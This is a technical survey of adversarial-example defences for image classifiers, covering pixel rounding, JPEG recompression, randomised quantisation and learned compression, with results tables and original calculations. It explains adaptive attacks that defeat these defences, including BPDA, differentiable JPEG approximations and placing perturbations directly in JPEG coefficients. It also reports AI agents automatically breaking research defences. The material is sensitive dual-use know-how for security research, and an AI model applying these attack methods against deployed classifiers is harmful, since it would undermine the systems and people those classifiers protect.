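An attacker still has to understand a defence and write an attack for it, but software has begun to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of 75 defences, of which 51 were real research code and 24 were tidy versions written for a course. For each defence, the agents had to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 pictures, changing colour pictures by at most 8 levels. An agent succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal value. The best agent on research code, which used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. Another, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

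The failures partly support the defenders. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form but obtained gradients from only 22. Nearly all of the nine that ran without yielding gradients contained a component with no straightforward differentiable version. In one case the agent invented a gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. When gradients existed but didn't help the attack, it never found the fix. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

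In early 2025, obfuscated gradients and old code could still stop an attacker who paid a few dollars for an agent and relied on it entirely. Overcoming either obstacle takes programming skill, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the count of 11 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what agents can break now. Colour-depth reduction is also easy for agents to break, because its substitute derivative is 1 and instructions for the attack have been public since 2018.

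### Rounding in newer defences

Researchers still build on colour-depth reduction. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) applies it to malware detection, where the input is a list of 2,381 numbers describing a program. The system keeps 8 bits when the network is confident and reduces the input to 6 or 4 bits as the network becomes less certain. It also sends uncertain cases to a second classifier that uses other features of the file. The paper reports attack success rates of 31% to 37%, compared with 28.6% for adversarial training, which requires much more computation.

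Their test meets the first requirement because the attacks treat the rounding as having a slope of 1 when computing gradients. This method is BPDA, known earlier as straight-through estimation. But all the attacks use gradients, so there is no independent check on the results. They also attribute the good result against C&W to "gradient disruption" by the rounding, yet conclude that the defence provides genuine robustness. If disrupted gradients explain the result, an attack that doesn't use gradients could do considerably better.

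Researchers also still use colour-depth reduction as a baseline for comparing other methods. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it and JPEG compression with a filter modelled on the retina. Accuracy with the two older methods falls to about 20% under FGSM and about 10% under an iterative attack, while accuracy with the retina filter is 44% to 71%. Training on noisy pictures raises the filter's accuracy further, but two of the three networks are then more accurate under the iterative attack than under FGSM (83% against 76%, and 85% against 79%). If both attacks had the same budget, this is the first warning sign on Athalye's list.

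## Why does coarse rounding protect handwritten digits but not photographs?

Ordinary 8-bit rounding leaves every original value in the middle of its bin (the range of values that round to the same result), half a level from the nearest edge. Coarser rounding makes the bins wider, but some original values then lie beside an edge, and a change of one level toward that edge moves them into the next bin.

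Rounding to eight values, spaced 36.4 levels apart, creates seven edges where the rounded value changes. If colour values are evenly spread over the scale, a one-level change can push 5.5% of them (14 of the 256 possible values) across an edge, and an eight-level change can push 44% (112 of 256). Each crossing changes the network's input by about 36 levels.

Only about half of these crossings go in the direction the attacker wants, so a one-level sign attack produces useful crossings in about 2.7% of the values. Each crossing changes a value by 36.4 levels, which makes the average change one level, the same as without rounding. With fewer allowed values, there are fewer crossings but larger jumps, and the two effects cancel if the picture's values are evenly spread. If the loss is also linear, coarse rounding does not weaken a sign attack on average (an original calculation). Rounding helps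 only if few of the picture's values lie near an edge.

### Robust accuracy on five kinds of pictures

Chen and colleagues attacked colour-depth reduction on five image datasets, using BPDA to get around the zero gradient of rounding. The table covers ordinary networks not trained on rounded images. Each pair of numbers gives the result without rounding, then with it. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothes and shoes.

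| Pictures | Budget in levels | Allowed values | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.5 | 2 | 99.17% / 98.76% | 0.00% / 75.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.5 | 2 | 91.18% / 77.18% | 0.00% / 38.07% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 8 | 97.35% / 95.06% | 7.83% / 18.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 8 | 95.01% / 83.66% | 4.20% / 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2 | 95.01% / 38.30% | 4.20% / 18.05% |
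| ImageNet | 1 | 8 | 94.50% / 88.10% | 27.50% / 30.80% |

On digits, rounding to black and white protected three quarters of the pictures from a very large perturbation and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel by only 2 levels, yet rounding to eight values raised robust accuracy by 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

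The ImageNet figures are probably too favourable, because the attack was a single step of one level. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, ran a ten-step attack with the same budget on the same type of network. Accuracy fell to 16.0% without rounding and 20.4% with four allowed values. With a budget of 4 levels, accuracy was 2.3% without rounding and 3.4% with it.

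Rounding also did little to improve the robustness of adversarially trained networks that classify photographs. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, rounding to eight values raised robust accuracy from 45.50% to 46.80%. On digits, rounding to two values raised it from 92.72% to 97.32%.

Part of the damage on CIFAR-10 came from showing the network much coarser pictures than it had learned from. When Chen and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on two-value pictures, clean accuracy recovered to 80.38% and robust accuracy reached 46.44%, compared with 4.20% for the undefended network. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that such rounding is unlikely to help on any but the simplest pictures. Still, adversarial training does better on both measures. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a one-step form of it, which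 needs little compute, reaches 76.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget, with 89.02% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is usually harder to withstand than a single one.

### Black, white and little in between

Most pixels in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are black or nearly white, unlike those in photographs, so they are far from the rounding threshold at 127.5. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) report in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* that 81% of the test pixels are exactly 0. They studied classifiers that turn each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, as thermometer encoding does, and look up the resulting patterns in tables instead of using a deep network. The pixel counts still apply to any classifier that uses the same thresholds.

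The table gives the share of pixels whose code can change if the attacker may move each pixel by up to 38 levels. The last column gives the success of a separate attack on 200 digits, which moves one pixel at a time just across a threshold. Its RMS size is limited to about 27 levels.

| Evenly spaced thresholds | Pixels that can change code | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 75.5% |
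| 4 | 10.3% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 95.0% |

The share rises to 100% because the lowest of six thresholds is at 36.4 levels, low enough for the perturbation to push a black pixel past it, whereas the lowest of four is at 51. The extra thresholds made the classifier much easier to fool and barely improved its clean accuracy, which stayed between 94.5% and 95.0% throughout.

These counts also show why jumps and crossings don't cancel on digits. With one threshold, about half of the 2.9% can cross in a direction that helps the attacker. Each crossing is worth 255 levels, so the average useful change is about 3.7 levels per pixel. Without rounding it would be at least 19, even allowing for the fact that a black pixel can't get darker. (This is an original calculation that assumes the gradient's signs have nothing to do with the pixel values.)

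The position of the thresholds matters as much as their number. One classifier in the study normally places its six thresholds where each pixel's training values are most common. Random noise of 25.5 levels cut its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and everything else unchanged, the same noise had no measurable effect.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested the role of pixel values directly. They pushed the values in CIFAR-10 pictures towards the two ends of the scale, so that at one setting 153 became 232. An ordinary network still recognised 92.9% of these pictures, compared with 95.0% of the originals. But the accuracy of adversarially trained networks against perturbations of up to 8 levels rose from 43.2% to 79.4%, and to 79.7% when every value was 0 or 255. Blurring digits lowered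 robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 76.5 levels from 95.1% to 83.1%, while purely black-and-white digits reached 98.1%.

A service that altered its uploads in the same way couldn't gain this much. Ding and colleagues let the attacker change the pictures after the alteration, when every value in a black-and-white picture was 127.5 levels from the edge between the two values. Someone who uploads a photograph changes it before the alteration, while many values are still close to that edge. This explains how two-value CIFAR-10 pictures can give 79.7% at 8 levels in one study and 46.44% at 2 levels in the other.

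### When allowed values can be both far apart and accurate

Chen and colleagues explain the difference as a conflict between two requirements. The allowed values must be far apart, so that an attacker can't easily move a pixel from one to the next. They must also be close to the original pixel values, so that the network still recognises the picture. Both requirements can be met only if the pixel values form tight clusters with wide gaps between them.

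They illustrate the conflict with a single pixel whose brightness scale is divided into many narrow stripes, belonging alternately to two classes. If rounding allows far fewer values than there are stripes, stripes of both classes fall into the same bin and accuracy suffers. Allowing about as many values as stripes makes the bins so narrow that a tiny change in brightness moves the pixel into another bin. An ordinary network's decision regions resemble these stripes, since a small perturbation is enough to move an image out of them.

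Choosing the colours more carefully doesn't resolve the conflict. Chen and colleagues built palettes from the training pictures by taking the most frequent colour, discarding all colours near it, and repeating. With 300 colours, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 91.30% clean accuracy but 7.60% robust accuracy at 2 levels. Choosing the palette with a standard clustering method gave 92.73% and 8.56%. The training pictures contain about four million distinct colours, which show no clear clusters when plotted.

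An attacker can produce far fewer different rounded pictures from a handwritten digit than from a photograph. In the median digit, 47 of the 784 pixels can flip, which allows 2⁴⁷ pictures, or about 140 trillion. (The paper's text gives the number of pictures as 47, but its formula makes 47 the exponent.) For the median CIFAR-10 photograph with a 300-colour palette, the number is 300²⁷⁶, which has 684 digits.

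Rounding provably works for pictures whose pixel colours form clusters. The proof assumes a set of true colours at least Γ apart, with every pixel within Γ/8 of one of them. An algorithm finds each true colour to within a distance ν, where Γ is more than 16ν. The proof covers any attacker whose budget is at most 5ν.

The paper leaves out the proof, which is simple arithmetic. In units of Γ/16, a pixel starts at most 2 from its true colour, and the attacker moves it by less than 5. It is then less than 7 from the true colour and less than 8 from the algorithm's version of that colour. Every other colour in the palette is more than 16 − 7 − 1 = 8 away. The pixel therefore rounds to the same colour as before, so the attack doesn't change the network's input, and the network only has to tolerate the small, fixed errors in the palette.

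Black and white are 255 levels apart, so the same reasoning covers perturbations of up to about 80 levels. For it to cover perturbations of 8 levels in photographs, the true colours would have to be more than 25.6 levels apart. At that spacing, every pixel would also have to be within 3.2 levels of a true colour. Real digits don't quite meet the assumptions either, because the edges of pen strokes are grey.

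### A certificate for individual digits

A defender can instead check each picture separately. Suppose a pixel lies at distance d* from its nearest allowed value and at distance d from another. A change of at most ε can increase the first distance to d* + ε and reduce the second to d − ε. The pixel can therefore switch to the other value only if

d < d* + 2ε,

ignoring exact ties. With 0 and 255 allowed, a pixel of 100 has distances of 100 and 155, so it can turn white only if the budget exceeds 27.5 levels. For ordinary 8-bit rounding, d* is 0 and d is 1, which gives the half-level guarantee again.

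If j pixels can switch between black and white, the attacker can produce at most 2ʲ different inputs. Chen and colleagues run the network on all of them. If it labels every one correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. They do not check digits with too many combinations, setting the limit between 2²⁵ (about 34 million) and 2³⁰ (about a billion).

| Budget on the 0 to 1 scale | In levels | Certified | At least one wrong label | Too many to check |
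|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The figure drops to 4.31% because nearly all digits had too many combinations to check at that budget, not because attacks succeeded. The method could not determine whether those digits were vulnerable. The 96.43% at a budget of 0.1 beat the best certified result that Chen and colleagues knew of, 94.18% from a far more complicated method. Zhang and Liang cite a newer training method that reached 97.7%.

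Coutinho and colleagues avoid the enumeration for their table-based classifiers. In the basic version, each table adds one vote or none to each label. If q tables read a pixel whose code can change, the right label loses at most q votes and any other label gains at most q. The classification therefore cannot change if the right label leads by more than 2q votes. Deep networks have no such simple limit on how much one pixel can affect the output.

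### Weaknesses that remain on digits

These guarantees assume a limit on how far each pixel may move. An attacker limited by Euclidean length instead can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. A length of 765 levels, the limit in Coutinho and colleagues' attack, is enough to move 36 black pixels to the middle of the scale, where rounding turns them white. This is why their attack succeeded 62% of the time even with a single threshold. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested several such measures of size and concluded that even MNIST is far from solved.

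Rounding can also erase differences that people rely on. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two pictures that a person reads as different digits, but that become identical once every pixel is rounded to black or white. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. A test of robust accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because it only checks whether the label stays the same.

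### Adding noise before rounding

Zhang and Liang tried to use random noise to make rounding less sensitive to small changes near the boundary between two colours. For each photograph, their defence picks five colours from a noisy sample of the picture's own pixels. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 32 levels to every pixel and replaces the pixel with the nearest of the five colours. A value exactly on a boundary is equally likely to fall on either side. Moving it by one level changes the odds only from 50% to about 51%, whereas with plain rounding the same move would be certain to change the rounded colour.

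They also prove a bound that holds for any network. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here the noisy versions of the original and attacked pictures. Noise with standard deviation σ on n colour values keeps the KL divergence at or below

nε² / (2σ²),

and rounding can only reduce it. Call the probability of the right label, minus that of the likeliest wrong one, the margin. An attack can lower the margin by at most √(2 · KL). The right label therefore stays the most likely one if the KL divergence is below half the squared margin, and a majority vote over repeated runs will probably find it. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed in one place.)

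The bound is almost useless for an Inception-sized photograph. Even with a perfect margin of 1, noise alone gives a guarantee only up to about 0.06 levels. Rounding cuts the bound on the KL divergence to about a third, which extends the guarantee to about 0.1 levels, in line with what Zhang and Liang report. An 8-bit file can't store such a small change, so for a service that accepts only 8-bit files, the proof adds nothing to the half-level guarantee.

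The measured results were much better than the proof guaranteed. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet pictures under a ten-step attack that averaged 100 random gradients at each step.

| Defence | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to four values | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then rounding to five colours | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

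Against perturbations of one level, noise alone provides all the protection. Rounding helps against larger perturbations, but accuracy was very low without noise. On digits, rounding and noise together reached 94.4% accuracy at 25.5 levels, below the 96.43% that Chen and colleagues could certify for rounding without noise, although the underlying networks probably differed.

The photograph results may overstate how well the defence works. Zhang and Liang computed the attack on a smooth version of the rounding, then tested the pictures on the real one. Athalye and colleagues had found that replacing the rounding in the forward calculation can make an attack far weaker. The smooth version, which the attack targeted directly, did about equally well (28.3% at 4 levels), so this mismatch can't fully explain the results. But the attack used only ten steps, and there was no gradient-free check.

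No later study seems to have attacked this exact defence, but similar ones have fared badly. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated a combination of noise and colour-depth reduction on ImageNet, though they needed perturbations at least a quarter larger than against rounding alone. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) breaks 13 defences and concludes that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it. Zhang and Liang have such a reason, but their proof covers only tiny perturbations.

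A further problem, according to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), is that an attacker can try again. If a file fools the classifier one time in ten, uploading it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The service can reduce this risk by running the network many times on each picture and taking a majority vote, but this takes more computation.

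### Training a network to ignore fine detail

Rounding can also help when it is used only during training. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* proposes training the network on a fine and a coarse version of each picture. The training penalises wrong labels on the fine version and the squared difference between the network's raw scores for the two versions.

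For CIFAR-10, the coarse version has eight allowed values, 32 levels apart. Before rounding, the procedure adds random noise of up to 8 levels in either direction, so values near the boundary between two rounding intervals don't always round the same way. A value of 137 always becomes 144, but 155 becomes 144 about 81% of the time and 176 otherwise.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8 levels |
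|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Fine and coarse versions | 82.4% | 34.4% |
| The same, without noise before rounding | 82.6% | 30.1% |
| Random noise in place of rounding | 82.6% | 31.9% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 47.0% |

The fourth row shows that rounding itself contributes little. Most of the gain comes from requiring the network to give similar scores to slightly different pictures, which makes it less sensitive to small changes of any kind.

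Unlike the rounding filters, this method leaves the gradient intact, and it passed several checks for obfuscated gradients. Restarting the attack from 1,000 random points lowered accuracy only from 35.6% to 34.9%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than the gradient attack. A variant with a different penalty failed a similar check, with its accuracy falling from 37.5% to 24.8% after 100 restarts.

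The method's main attraction was speed. One pass through the training pictures took 69 seconds, compared with 258 for full adversarial training. In 2020 the simplest fast alternative, training on one-step FGSM attacks, left networks with 0% accuracy against iterative attacks. Newer one-step methods avoid this collapse. The best one in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reaches 42.43% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels under AutoAttack, with 79.81% clean accuracy, although on a larger network. There seems to be no independent test of the 2020 method, so it is unclear how much of its 34.4% would remain under AutoAttack.

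## Does JPEG recompression protect better than rounding?

Coarse rounding fails on photographs because many of their pixel values are close to a cutoff. JPEG also discards information by rounding, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. In most photographs the fine patterns have strengths near zero, far from any cutoff, like the black pixels of a handwritten digit. Recompressing an image as a JPEG therefore removes many whole-number perturbations that ordinary rounding leaves untouched. Attackers who include JPEG in their calculations still fool the classifier, largely by putting the perturbation into coarser patterns.

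### How JPEG discards detail

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, divide the compression into these steps:

1. The encoder converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue.
2. It averages the two colour channels over squares of 2 × 2 pixels, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour.
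3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values.
4. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a uniform area to a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is called its coefficient.
5. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

The file stores these whole numbers. To display the picture, a decoder multiplies them by the step sizes, reverses the transform and the colour conversion, and rounds the pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255.

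The quality setting q multiplies every standard step in the table by 50/q when q is below 50 and by 2 − q/50 otherwise, so quality 25 doubles the steps and quality 75 halves them. The steps are larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones.

Suppose a coarse pattern has a step of 10 and a coefficient of 40, which the file stores as 4. If an attack raises the coefficient to 44, the encoder rounds 4.4 to 4 and the decoder restores 40, so the change vanishes. If the attack raises it to 46, the encoder rounds 4.6 to 5 and the change grows from 6 to 10. At the same quality, the finest pattern has a step of 99, so an attack must move a zero coefficient by at least 49.5 to change the decoded value.

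The cosine transform preserves Euclidean length, so changing one brightness coefficient by c changes the block's 64 pixels by an RMS of c/8 levels. The table uses this to convert half a quantization step into levels (an original calculation).

| Brightness pattern | Standard step | Vanishes below, quality 75 | Vanishes below, quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16 | 0.5 levels | 2.0 levels |
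| Coarse, smallest step | 10 | 0.3 levels | 1.3 levels |
| Medium | 68 | 2.1 levels | 8.5 levels |
| Finest | 99 | 3.1 levels | 12.4 levels |

At quality 75, JPEG tolerates a uniform change of half a pixel level, the same as rounding does, but it tolerates larger changes in finer patterns.

These limits hold only if the original coefficient is a multiple of the step, as in a photograph already compressed with the same table. A change of only half a unit moves a coefficient of 44.5 to the cutoff at 45. This matters less for fine patterns, because most of their coefficients are close to zero, which is a multiple of every step.

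*Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) derives a guarantee from the half-step rule. If no pixel changes by more than ε levels, the perturbation in a block has a Euclidean length of at most 8ε, so no coefficient can change by more than 8ε. Steps larger than 16ε therefore erase the perturbation, again provided that the original coefficients are multiples of the steps. For a one-level attack at quality 75, 43 of the 64 brightness steps exceed 16. For an eight-level attack, every step would have to exceed 128, but even at quality 50 the largest is 121.

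### Tests in which the attacker ignored JPEG

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested FGSM against OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, and recompressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75. The network's normal accuracy was 58%. An attack that changed each pixel by at most one level reduced accuracy to 23%, and JPEG raised it to 48%. JPEG helped less against larger changes, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% at five levels and from 9% to 17% at ten.

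The step sizes roughly explain these results. If the signs of an FGSM perturbation look random within a block, each brightness coefficient changes by about ε on average. Half the smallest step at quality 75 is 2.5. By this report's own estimate, most of a one-level attack therefore disappears, while much of a five-level attack survives in the coarser patterns.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any change of the same size would restore accuracy. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the attacked picture. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery depends on where JPEG makes its changes. Ordinary rounding leaves whole-number perturbations of one level unchanged, so this is evidence that JPEG removes more than rounding does.

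In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) used retraining to address the loss of accuracy on compressed pictures. They trained nine networks on pictures of different JPEG qualities, and each network voted on nine compressed versions of the upload, for 81 votes in total. Under an FGSM attack of about 5 levels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.0% to 79.6%. On traffic signs, under an attack of about 20 levels, it rose from 41.0% to 73.4%. Some of the gain comes from replacing the original network, because the attacker had computed the perturbations on it.

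In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) describe their next system, which compresses each 8 × 8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and needs only four retrained networks. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The FGSM attacks in the table change each pixel value by at most 4 levels.

| Defence | Unattacked | C&W | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
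|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

JPEG probably contributes little to the near-complete recovery from C&W and DeepFool. Using the 4-level FGSM attack as a reference, the relative distortions reported for these two attacks correspond to RMS sizes of about 0.17 and 0.13 levels. At those sizes, saving the picture as an ordinary PNG would remove almost all of the effect (an original calculation using the Gaussian model from earlier). The comparison includes median filters and other smoothing methods but not plain 8-bit rounding. The results for the two FGSM attacks are better evidence about JPEG because those perturbations are large enough to survive being saved.

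Liu and colleagues compared JPEG with pixel rounding, using settings that lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by at most one percentage point. Averaged over six attacks on ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 21.8% with 5-bit rounding and 21.3% with JPEG at quality 90. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation but also damages the picture. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that accuracy on attacked pictures first rises with the compression level and then falls, because removing perturbations in the coarse patterns requires compression strong enough to harm recognition.

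Liu and colleagues' own defence changes the table to suit networks instead of human eyes. It uses a step of 20 for the 15 patterns that vary most across photographs and 30 for the rest. This raised average accuracy to 56%. A second version also applies the table in the camera, before the attacker gets the picture. It reached 91%, because the original coefficients then start on multiples of the steps. That version suits a system with a trusted camera, but not one that accepts uploaded files, because an attacker can then start from any photograph.

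### Building JPEG into the attack

None of those tests involved an attacker who knew about the compression. Rounding coefficients gives a gradient of zero, as rounding pixels does, so an attacker needs a substitute. Shin and Song replaced the rounding with

r(x) = ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³,

where ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number. A coefficient of 4.4 steps becomes 4.064, and the result never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. The slope at 4.4 is 0.48, but at 4.05 it is below 0.01. The gradient is therefore almost zero for coefficients near the middle of a rounding interval, including most of those for fine patterns, and the attack concentrates on changes that have a chance of surviving.

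Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and converted every attacked picture to 8 bits before testing it against real JPEG compression. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step attack with a limit of one level.

| Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Ignores JPEG | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
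| Models quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| Models all four cases | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

At quality 25, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 12.9% when the attacker modelled the compression, with no increase in the limit. The difference was larger when the attacker had to produce a chosen label. With a limit of 7 levels, attacks that ignored JPEG succeeded on 0.1% of pictures at quality 25, while those that modelled all four cases succeeded on 69.1%.

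*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025) repeated the comparison at eight quality settings, using ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and an iterative FGSM attack of 4 levels. Each pair below gives accuracy when the attacker ignores JPEG, then when the attacker models it. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet.

| JPEG quality | ResNet-50 | ViT |
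|---|---|---|
| 95 | 34.3% / 15.2% | 7.9% / 7.5% |
| 75 | 96.1% / 23.5% | 25.3% / 8.7% |
| 50 | 98.8% / 25.8% | 61.3% / 9.1% |
| 25 | 99.1% / 28.9% | 89.8% / 11.1% |
| 5 | 93.2% / 22.4% | 92.5% / 13.5% |

Without JPEG, the attack left accuracies of about 6% and 4%. Someone who tested the ResNet at quality 25 with only the careless attack would conclude that JPEG had solved the problem. The study's defended pipeline used a differentiable approximation of JPEG throughout, so its figures may differ somewhat from those from ordinary JPEG software.

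Liu and colleagues got a better result for JPEG against an adaptive attack, BPDA, which treated the whole compression step as having a slope of 1. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 0% with both colour-depth reduction and JPEG at quality 75. With JPEG at quality 10 it was 45%, although accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 78% to 61%. The strongest version of their own quantization table left 60% accuracy under attack. They acknowledge that the defence is not immune to the attack.

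Using a slope of 1 for strong compression gives the attacker a poor gradient, because the compression erases most fine patterns and the gradient doesn't reflect this. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-50 behind JPEG with a limit of 8 levels. Accuracy fell to 10.0% with a slope of 1, 5.2% with gradients through a smooth version of JPEG, and 0.2% with gradients through a small network trained to imitate JPEG. With a limit of 2 levels, a 400-step attack using the smooth version reduced accuracy to 1.4%. The 45% and 60% are therefore weak evidence that strong compression resists an attacker who models it well.

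The smooth version can be inaccurate. Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, found that earlier approximations had left out several details of real JPEG, such as limits on the decoded pixel values and the rounding of the step table. Including these details improved the match with real JPEG by 3.47 decibels on average, which cuts the squared error by more than half, and by up to 9.51 decibels at low quality, which cuts it to about a ninth. An attack that fails at low quality with an older approximation may therefore succeed with a more accurate one.

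### Unknown, random and repeated compression

Keeping the JPEG quality setting secret usually stops an attacker who prepares for only one value and guesses wrong. In Shin and Song's experiments, the attacker aimed for a specific wrong label and could change each pixel value by at most 9 levels. Attacks built for quality 75 succeeded 94.6% of the time at that setting, but only 6.0% at quality 50 and 0.7% at quality 25.

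They added up gradients for several settings, with more weight on those where the attack was doing worst. The resulting attack succeeded 96.3%, 93.4% and 82.9% of the time at the three qualities, and 98.5% without JPEG. The average RMS size rose from 3.1 levels for an attack that ignored JPEG to 3.5. An attacker who can't find out a service's setting can therefore cover the likely range with a slightly larger perturbation. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) proposes an attack that doesn't need the quality setting. The attack smooths the perturbation so that less of it lies in the fine patterns.

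An attacker can average gradients over random draws of SHIELD's choices for each block, as against other randomised defences. This avoids having to guess the combination, which would be impractical because a picture of 299 × 299 pixels has more than 1,400 blocks. Das and colleagues said it was unclear whether Shin and Song's attack would work against SHIELD, and they tested only attackers who were unaware of the defence.

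Repeated compression gave one of the most impressive results. In the study with ten classes, five rounds of JPEG at quality 25 kept accuracy above 90% against an 8-level attack, even though the attacker computed gradients through all five rounds. This should have raised suspicion, because the first round already puts the coefficients on multiples of the steps. Further rounds with the same table change the picture very little, so they can't remove much more of the perturbation. But approximate gradients easily become useless when chained through many rounds. The follow-up, *Keep It Real*, attributes most of the robustness to these useless gradients. Accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used.

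### Writing the attack into the JPEG file

An attacker who uploads a JPEG can also choose the whole numbers stored in the file, which makes every coefficient a multiple of its step in the table. If the service recompresses the picture with the same table and doesn't resize or shift it first, nearly all the brightness coefficients return to the values the attacker chose, much as rounding leaves whole-number pixels unchanged. Rounding the decoded pixels moves each coefficient by only a fraction of a unit, and at quality 75 it would have to move at least 2.5 units, half the smallest step, to round to a different value.

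Gradient-guided rounding carries over from pixels to coefficients. Suppose the original coefficient is a multiple of its step Q and the attacker can move it by either c or c − 1 steps, where c is the larger number. Because the transform preserves Euclidean length, the squared distortion now differs by Q²(2c − 1), while the linear loss differs by gQ, where g is the gradient for that coefficient. The best choice is c if

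λg ≤ Q(1 − 2c).

With a step of 1, this is the same rule as for pixels. With a step of 99, a first step away from the original is worthwhile only if the gradient is 99 times as strong. An attack that follows this rule therefore changes the coarse patterns first, unless the classifier is exceptionally sensitive to a fine one. This is the report's own extension of Bonnet and colleagues' rule, for the brightness channel.

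*AdvDrop* (2021) attacks a classifier by removing information from the image, rather than by adding a perturbation and protecting it from compression. The attacker adjusts the step sizes so that rounding removes details the classifier depends on, though people may not notice the loss. Further compression is a poor defense against this attack because it removes more detail and can't restore what is already gone.

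### Learned compression under adaptive attack

Newer defences replace JPEG with one neural network that compresses the picture and another that reconstructs it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes an early example, ComDefend, whose first network is meant to keep the picture's structure and drop the perturbation. Some recent systems also train the second network to make the reconstruction look realistic. If compression has removed the texture of a tree's leaves, for instance, that network generates a plausible new texture, which may replace the attacker's changes along with the original detail.

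*Keep It Real* contains the most thorough test of this idea. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4 levels. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the adaptive attacks, each run for ten steps.

| Compression | Unattacked | Attacker ignores it | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
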